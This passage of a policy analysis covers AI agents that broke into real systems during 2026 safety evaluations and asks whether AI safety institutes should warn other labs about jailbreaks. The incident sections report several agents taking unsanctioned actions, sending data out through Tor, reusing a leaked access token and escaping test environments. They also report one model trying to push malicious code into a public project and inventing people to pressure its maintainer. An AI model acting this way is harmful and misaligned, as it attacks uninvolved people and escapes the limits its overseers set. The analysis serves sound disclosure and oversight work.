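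Other labs already knew about the faulty setup by August, so Google's silence withheld little they needed to secure their own tests. But it also withheld evidence about how models behave. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic's researchers would presumably have liked to know that a competitor's model had stopped.

Irregular could describe the fault fairly freely because it was largely Irregular's own and revealed nothing about how any lab built or protected its models. Irregular later blamed "human oversight" for using a real company's name and promised to monitor its logs better, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. It also planned faster information sharing between the parties involved, which suggests it thought the news had spread too slowly.

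### UK AISI's own test goes wrong

The accidental internet connection explains the break-ins in Irregular's environment, but not the others. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguished the setup errors at Meta and Anthropic from the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's models found their own way online. UK AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access, as Anthropic also pointed out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

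UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models attacked two simulated networks in 122 runs. The testers switched off the developers' filters against hacking and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The testers did not tell the agents which online actions were forbidden. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules.

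Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

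On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. They briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, the same day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. OpenAI heard on 3 August, the day before the institute published its report. The institute told GitHub before publication but did not disclose when it told Anthropic, whose model caused most of the trouble.

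In its notice to OpenAI, UK AISI could not fully explain what GPT-5.6 Sol had done without describing what a competitor's model had done. GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public, trying to find a way into the simulated network. The token almost certainly came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, the only other model that took unsanctioned actions. OpenAI did not name the other lab in its post, but UK AISI publicly named Mythos 5 the same day.

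Warning UK AISI might have been more valuable than any warning the institute could have given. Its evaluation began four days after OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped break into Hugging Face, and two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests. Anthropic had found all three of its incidents the day before, including Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package. For the evaluation, UK AISI gave both models open internet access with their hacking filters off.

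Anthropic wrote that it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and did not mention notifying UK AISI. A call from Anthropic on 24 July might have led the institute to postpone its test or restrict what the agents could do online. But Anthropic thought at the time that the problem lay mainly in a contractor's setup, which UK AISI wasn't using. The institute could also have drawn on OpenAI's public post, and it later acknowledged it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

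### No recorded notice from CAISI

No published account of these incidents mentions CAISI warning any lab. CAISI had testing agreements with three of the four labs, but none of the known break-ins happened in a CAISI test. Its staff could have warned others only after hearing about the break-ins from Irregular, UK AISI or a company.

American officials had a chance to discuss the break-ins with the labs on 4 August, the day UK AISI and OpenAI published their accounts. The White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers that day about its new testing framework, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. Google and Meta had not yet confirmed a break-in. Whether anyone raised the incidents at the meeting is not public.

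In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called "misconfigurations" in test environments unacceptable and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Disclosure rules would give officials more findings to pass on, but would not by themselves require officials to warn other labs.

OpenAI voluntarily promised to set up clearer ways of notifying others about incidents in outside tests, and to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other labs to agree on safer practices. These steps would address what went wrong in July better than a testing agreement between one lab and one institute, because Irregular's fault affected several labs.

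### How quickly the news moved

The dates in the table come from the companies and UK AISI, except those for Google, which come from Willison. The third column shows how each developer learned that its own model was involved.

| Incident | When it happened | How the developer learned | When it knew | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | July | Its own security team and investigation | By 21 July | 21 July |
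| Anthropic models, three incidents | April onwards | Its own search, after OpenAI's post | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI model, Irregular's test | Not given | Notice from Irregular | 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI model, UK AISI's test | 25–28 July | Notice from UK AISI | 3 August | 4 August |
| Anthropic model, UK AISI's test | 25–28 July | Not given | Not given | 4 August |
| Meta model, Irregular's test | Not given | Notice from Irregular | By 5 August | 5 August |
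| Anthropic model, fourth incident | January | Its own staff, while gathering records for METR | August | 9 September |
| Google model, three companies | May | Not given | July | 18 September |

Once someone knew about a problem, the next company usually heard within days. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's post, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular. UK AISI took longer to tell OpenAI, but it had already stopped the tests and was still reviewing the runs.

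Finding the problem took much longer. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, and Google's May break-ins until July. At most steps, a faster channel between labs would have saved a few days, while regular checks of test records could have saved months. The main exception is that if OpenAI had understood the warning signs it missed and told other labs in June, Anthropic and UK AISI might have tightened their tests before the worst incidents.

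News of a jailbreak would probably travel more slowly than news of a break-in, which leaves evidence on the victim's computers and gives the victim reason to investigate and complain. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May, and that others had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, according to its findings as Willison quotes them. A jailbreak that works on two labs' chatbots can leave no such evidence, and the second lab has no victim to alert it.

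Google kept quiet for weeks about break-ins that a faulty test had made possible. Labs and institutes would probably be even more secretive about a weakness in an unreleased model's safeguards.

The published dates can't rule out earlier private contact. Staff at the labs may have called one another or used the Frontier Model Forum's channel, and an official at either institute may have passed on a tip that nobody mentioned afterwards. Anthropic's statement that OpenAI's post prompted its search is good evidence of why the search began, but not of everything its staff had heard. The record is thinnest for Meta, which promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. The retrospective could at least show when Irregular notified Meta and whether Meta had already heard about the problem from anyone else.

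## Should an institute warn other labs, and on what terms?

An institute that finds a flaw in one lab's model can usually send other labs a general warning with little harm to that lab, provided the lab gets a few days' head start on a fix. A detailed warning is much harder to justify without the lab's consent. The public debate has mostly been about what labs should tell governments, not what governments should tell other labs, so several of the arguments below address a related question.

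### The case for a warning

A tester who works with several labs can recognise a flaw their models share, which each lab would see only in its own model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies this reasoning to dangerous abilities. If one company's model turns out to be good at attacking power grids, other companies need time to check whether theirs are too, and governments may want to test models trained at a similar scale.

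The agent-hijacking contests gave the best evidence that different labs' models share flaws, and the summer's break-ins also suggest this. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, noted that after OpenAI's incident, developers quickly found similar cases at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. But several of those cases came from one contractor's faulty setup, so they are better evidence of problems in shared test environments than of shared weaknesses in models.

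A tested lab has little reason to tell other labs about flaws found in its model. If lab A tells lab B about a jailbreak, B can make its product safer, but A faces some embarrassment and more people learn how to break its model. A still has some interest in B's safety, because a disaster involving any chatbot would probably bring new rules for every lab. That may explain why labs share some things voluntarily, but the incentive is weak just before a launch. An institute has no product to sell, an advantage the British government had in mind when it suggested in 2023 that its institute could be a trusted intermediary.

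An institute also takes a risk by staying silent. Suppose its staff know that a trick works on lab A's model and suspect that it works on lab B's. If someone then uses the trick on B's model to write malicious code, officials will have to explain why they did not warn lab B.

### Labs might stop cooperating

Labs give institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily, so a lab that resents an institute's warning to other labs can stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that runs a sharing channel for labs, argued in a May 2026 issue brief that information sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The Forum was writing about information that companies volunteer, but a lab that hands over a model with its safeguards switched off has the same worries.

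A lab could also cooperate less without leaving. It might keep sending models but stop explaining how its filters work, and outsiders would probably never notice.

Warning lab B about a flaw found in lab A's model is worthwhile if the good the warning does, *W*, is greater than *p* × *V*. Here *p* is the chance that the warning makes A withdraw from testing, and *V* is the value of the future testing the institute would then lose. Because *V* includes every flaw the institute would have found in A's later models, even a small *p* can make a useful warning not worth sending. A general notice that hides A's identity makes *p* much smaller. It also makes *W* smaller, but not by much if B's engineers can find the flaw from a short description.

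One reply to the objection is that every lab would give up a little secrecy but also receive warnings about flaws found in other labs' models. This exchange works well for labs with similar defences, but less well for the lab with the best ones. In the late 2025 contest, attacks carried over from the strongest model to weaker ones much better than the other way round. The lab with the strongest safeguards would therefore supply the most useful warnings and benefit least from the others, and its departure would hurt the institute most.

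Labs may also have reasons unrelated to warnings to keep working with the institutes. A company that stopped working with CAISI would annoy a government that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. UK AISI has less leverage, and in the autumn it lost early access to some American models for about a month even though it had sent no warnings. British law leaves officials freer to send a warning than American law does, but British testers risk more by sending one that a lab dislikes.

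### A warning could give away secrets or teach an attack

British ministers cite commercial sensitivities when they decline to discuss which models UK AISI has tested, and the Forum says it built its own channel to protect intellectual property. The concern is reasonable, because explaining why lab A's filter failed may also reveal how the filter works. A dishonest employee at lab B, or anyone who steals B's files, could also misuse a description of the attack.

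A general message like the one in the legal example often avoids both problems. It may be all that Lab B's own specialists need, since attacking models is their job.

A one-line hint isn't enough for every flaw. Some jailbreaks took UK AISI's experts hours to develop with inside information from the lab, and B's engineers would probably search for a long time and find nothing if they had only a hint. The institute would need A's consent to say more. It could make it easier for A to consent by limiting what B may do with the information. The Forum's agreement already sets such limits, as described below, and its members evidently found them good enough to sign.

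Findings about dangerous abilities are harder to disguise, because they reveal a competitor's progress. Instead of sharing the findings, the institute could send every lab the test or offer to run it for them.

### A leak before the fix

Every extra person who knows about an unrepaired flaw might reveal it. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab receiving a detailed warning has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before lab A fixes the flaw. With five recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. If lab A can fix the flaw in a day, as OpenAI did with the ChatGPT Agent flaws, waiting a day before telling anyone else has almost no downside.

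*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* says defenders can act in time only if attackers either don't know that a capability exists or can't get access to a model that has it. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, and it makes an unreleased model a special case. If news of its flaw leaks, attackers can't use the flaw on that model, which isn't public yet, but they could use it on lab B's model if that one is public and has the same weakness. B's users would then be most at risk from a leak and would also gain most from a warning.

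Waiting for a complete fix can also mean waiting indefinitely. UK AISI could not confirm that OpenAI's last repairs to GPT-5.5 had worked, and Anthropic disclosed one weakness while still working on it. A rule that other labs are warned only after the tested lab finishes its fix needs a deadline, because otherwise that lab could delay the warning by working slowly. If attackers are already using the weakness, secrecy protects very little and the institute should warn the other labs at once.

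### Officials might favour some companies

Because warnings are valuable, officials could use them to favour some labs over others. An official could tell a well-connected lab on Monday and its rival on Friday, or investigate one company's models more gently than another's. Stan (2026) made a similar complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* about the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models, which the large companies had read.

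To limit favouritism, an institute could send the same notice to every lab on a published list at the same time, and publish the number of notices it sent each year. This would stop officials from using the notices to tip off a favoured lab, but they could still do so privately or test one company more thoroughly than another.

Someone also has to decide which labs receive warnings. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should reach beyond the leading labs, and point to University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Their argument would extend warnings to developers of open models. But several of the best-known developers are Chinese, and an American official would struggle to justify warning DeepSeek about a weakness in Google's model, even if many Americans run DeepSeek's.

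The list could also carry too many warnings. The Forum's brief cautions that vague sharing schemes overwhelm participants with reports that lack context or priority. Ferreira (2026) writes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum has since proposed a way to rank jailbreaks. It would grade each one on how much ability it gives the attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use, much as security teams score software flaws. An institute could adopt the scale and promise to warn other labs only about jailbreaks above a certain grade. Publishing the threshold would also make it harder for officials to be selective about which warnings they send.

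### Could the labs warn each other instead?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit that began in July 2023. In June 2026 its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

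The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and attempts to corrupt a model's training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind them and how they work.
- Worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

These categories cover most of what an institute might find. Labs would probably be most protective of the third category, but they still agreed to include it. However, members are not required to describe unreleased models.

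The agreement also limits how members may use the information they receive. The issue brief lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security, including strengthening safeguards, designing tests, planning for incidents and training a model to close a known safety gap. A lab that learned of a jailbreak of a rival's model could train its own model to resist it, but apparently could not use the information to build a more capable product.

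Before members signed, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. By February 2026 members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum used the material to build test datasets for prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May it reported that sharing had led to concrete security improvements at member firms.

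Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The Forum has not published the number of items its members shared or an example of a flaw fixed as a result. The agreement is not public either, and in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one commenter complained that this made it impossible to tell how the Forum would enforce it, if at all. The same commenter thought company lawyers and press officers might approve sharing research with other labs more readily than publishing it. That seems right, and it gives private sharing an advantage over a public notice.

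The institutes do not appear to take part in the Forum's information-sharing agreement. When the agreement began, the Forum restricted sharing to its members, and in May 2026 it was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". NIST has hosted the Forum's slides at a workshop, so the two are in contact, but this does not show that CAISI can see what members exchange. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that many developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including with CAISI. He wanted policymakers to strengthen the existing channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law and on when the government might make public what companies tell it.

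Direct sharing between labs has some advantages. It doesn't expose a federal official to prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act, and the Forum's lawyers have already worked on the antitrust questions. The people who exchange the information will also write the fix.

The main weakness is that lab A still decides whether to tell the others. All four labs whose models broke into real systems in 2026 were members, yet nothing in their public accounts suggests that the channel spread the news faster.

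Another gap is that neither CAISI nor the Forum can reach every major American lab by itself. CAISI has agreements with five labs, but one of them, xAI, is not a Forum member. If testers found a flaw common to all five labs' models, a warning sent through the Forum could miss xAI, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. The Forum does include Amazon and Meta, which have not announced testing agreements with CAISI.

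An institute could combine the two approaches. It would report the flaw to lab A, ask A to pass it on through the Forum, and check two weeks later whether A had done so. The Forum's published categories don't depend on who discovered a flaw, so A could share a government finding there unless the testing agreement forbids it. If A hadn't shared it, the institute could send its own general notice. This would respect A's secrets and the Forum's existing arrangements while making it harder for A to withhold the flaw from other labs.

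Some labs may prefer less government involvement. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies planned their own standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Such a body could require its members to warn one another, which the Forum's voluntary agreement doesn't do, but the institutes might again have no part in it.

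### A coordinator in the middle

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a more ambitious system, modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. Its designers interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and other organisations, and revised the plan as they went. The plan divides participants into three roles.

Under the proposal, anyone who finds that a model has a dangerous ability reports it to a coordinator, ideally an office inside the US government with legal protection for the people who report to it. The finder can be the developer, an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester, and the proposal names both the American and British institutes. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to defenders who can do something about the danger, including government agencies, companies that make synthetic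 DNA, and other AI companies.

In one of the proposal's hypothetical scenarios, a company finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the cybersecurity agency CISA, giving defenders time to prepare before the public learns of the ability. A rival lab could use the same time to test its own model, restrict access to it or delay a release.

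This design deals with several of the objections. The coordinator can tell lab B to check for an ability without explaining how lab A's model acquired it, and can tell only those who need to know. The tester who found the problem doesn't have to choose whom to warn, which might help the institute stay on good terms with A.

The proposal also has weaknesses. The coordinator would hold a collection of dangerous information that spies would want to steal. The proposal notes that companies afraid of liability might report too much and overwhelm the office. It focuses on abilities, so a jailbreak would fit awkwardly, although it suggests sharing evidence that a model is inclined to cause extreme harm. It also built on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

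The White House may now be assembling part of such a system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for labs to report them to federal officials.

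Hoefer argues that harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same facts, but in the process Hoefer describes, labs report only to officials. To become an early-warning system, the process would also have to require officials to send relevant reports to other labs.

### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress have written several bills that would give CAISI or its work a firmer legal basis. The bills' main provisions on testing and reporting would give officials more information and somewhat more freedom to share it, but would not require them to warn other labs.

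The most relevant bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored in June 2026. PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* lists it as H.R. 9363, still in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish CAISI in law under a slightly different name, with $20 million a year, about twice its current budget. The centre would "support the exchange of information" between federal agencies and outside organisations to reduce AI risks. It could publish its evaluations and share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that US law treats as adversaries.

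An exchange runs in both directions, so a lawyer could argue that this covers telling lab B about a risk found at lab A. That would matter because the Trade Secrets Act allows disclosures that Congress has authorised. But the wording is vague, and a court might want much clearer language before accepting that Congress meant to let officials reveal one company's secrets to another.

The bill's confidentiality clause also leaves unclear whether the centre may warn other labs. Information that a developer gives the centre "may not be made public" without the developer's consent, and no government may use it to regulate that company. A private message to one competitor arguably doesn't make anything public, so the clause might not forbid a cross-lab warning, though a lab's lawyers would surely argue that it does. The clause covers information from the developer, so it may not apply to a jailbreak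 that CAISI's own staff invent. A sentence allowing the director to notify other developers of a serious flaw, without naming the first company, would settle most of these questions.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had circulated a much longer draft two weeks earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to CAISI within 15 days of discovering it or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The definition includes "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which on a broad reading covers a successful jailbreak.

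CAISI might then receive reports from two labs about the same weakness. But the draft limits access to the reports to staff with a specific need to know, and the centre's yearly account to Congress and the president would contain only anonymised totals. The first account would be due by January 2028, too late to help fix a current flaw. The draft allows CAISI to include advice on known AI vulnerabilities in a public toolkit, so it could share general lessons sooner. The draft would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the labs' reports. The Forum's concern about penalties applies here, since some companies may write more cautiously if prosecutors will read their reports.

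According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the draft framework would also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act until 2035, though that law is poorly suited to ordinary jailbreaks.

Another House bill, House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, describes a voluntary programme to collect and track AI vulnerabilities and failures, which NIST would run in consultation with CISA. It supports a national database and common definitions. If labs could search the database, it might become the simplest way for a finding to reach them, provided that CAISI entered its own discoveries. The database's value would depend heavily on who can read it and how soon after a flaw is reported. Public access would also help attackers find flaws to exploit, while restricting access to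 officials would mean that labs got no warning from it.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in February, would have the centre meet with companies and agencies twice a year to share advice on how to build tests. A flaw found in January might not come up until June. One of the sponsors, Maria Cantwell, went further in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes her plan for enforceable federal standards, an independent audit before release, and reporting of serious failures. Mandatory testing would remove the fear that labs will withdraw, which is the best reason an institute now has for not warning other labs.

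### One flaw under four rules

In this invented example, an institute finds the split-request flaw from the legal example in lab A's public chatbot on 1 March 2027 (day 0). Labs B and C have the same flaw and don't know it. The institute tells A the same day, and A fixes its filter on day 5.

The table shows who knows about the flaw under four possible rules. Under the consent rule, A agrees on day 6, once its own users are safe, and the institute briefs B and C that afternoon. Under the notice rule, the institute sends every lab the same short message on day 2 without naming A. Under the publication rule, it publishes the details after 90 days, a common deadline for disclosing software flaws.

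| Rule | Day 0 (1 March) | Day 7 (8 March) | Day 90 (30 May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell lab A only | Institute and A | Institute and A | Institute and A |
| Tell others with A's consent | Institute and A | Institute, A, B and C, in detail | Institute, A, B and C, in detail |
| Anonymised notice to all labs | Institute and A | Institute and A in detail, all other labs in outline | Institute and A in detail, all other labs in outline |
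| Publish after 90 days | Institute and A | Institute and A | Everyone, including attackers |

Suppose labs B and C each need ten days to repair their filters once they understand a flaw. If the institute tells only lab A, the other two labs can't start repairs until they find the flaw themselves or learn of it from an attack, and their users stay exposed until the repairs are done.

If A consents, B and C finish on day 16. If A refuses, or its lawyers take three months to answer, the result is the same as telling only A.

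The anonymised notice reaches B and C four days earlier, but they have to work out what it means. If that takes five days, they finish on day 17, almost as soon as they would with A's consent, and the institute doesn't need that consent. However, all the labs have a hint about the flaw for three days before A has fixed it. The institute could avoid this by sending the notice on day 6, but B and C would then finish on day 21.

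Publication alone is the worst rule for B and C's users in this example. B and C learn of the flaw on day 90, at the same time as attackers, who then have ten days to use it. Publication's one advantage is that it reaches developers nobody thought to put on the list, but it works much better as a backup to direct notice. If an institute sent the notice on day 6 and promised to publish on day 90, B and C would have 84 days to prepare and a good reason not to ignore the message.

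Small changes to this case would alter the best choice. If C makes open models, no repair will reach the copies people have already downloaded, and publishing the prompts on day 90 would help people misuse those copies. The institute should then publish only the general lesson. If the flaw depends on a quirk of A's filter, B and C have nothing to fix, and a warning would waste their time. If the institute also tests B's model, it could try split requests there on day 1 and report the result as an ordinary finding about B. Only C would then have to wait for a decision about the rules.
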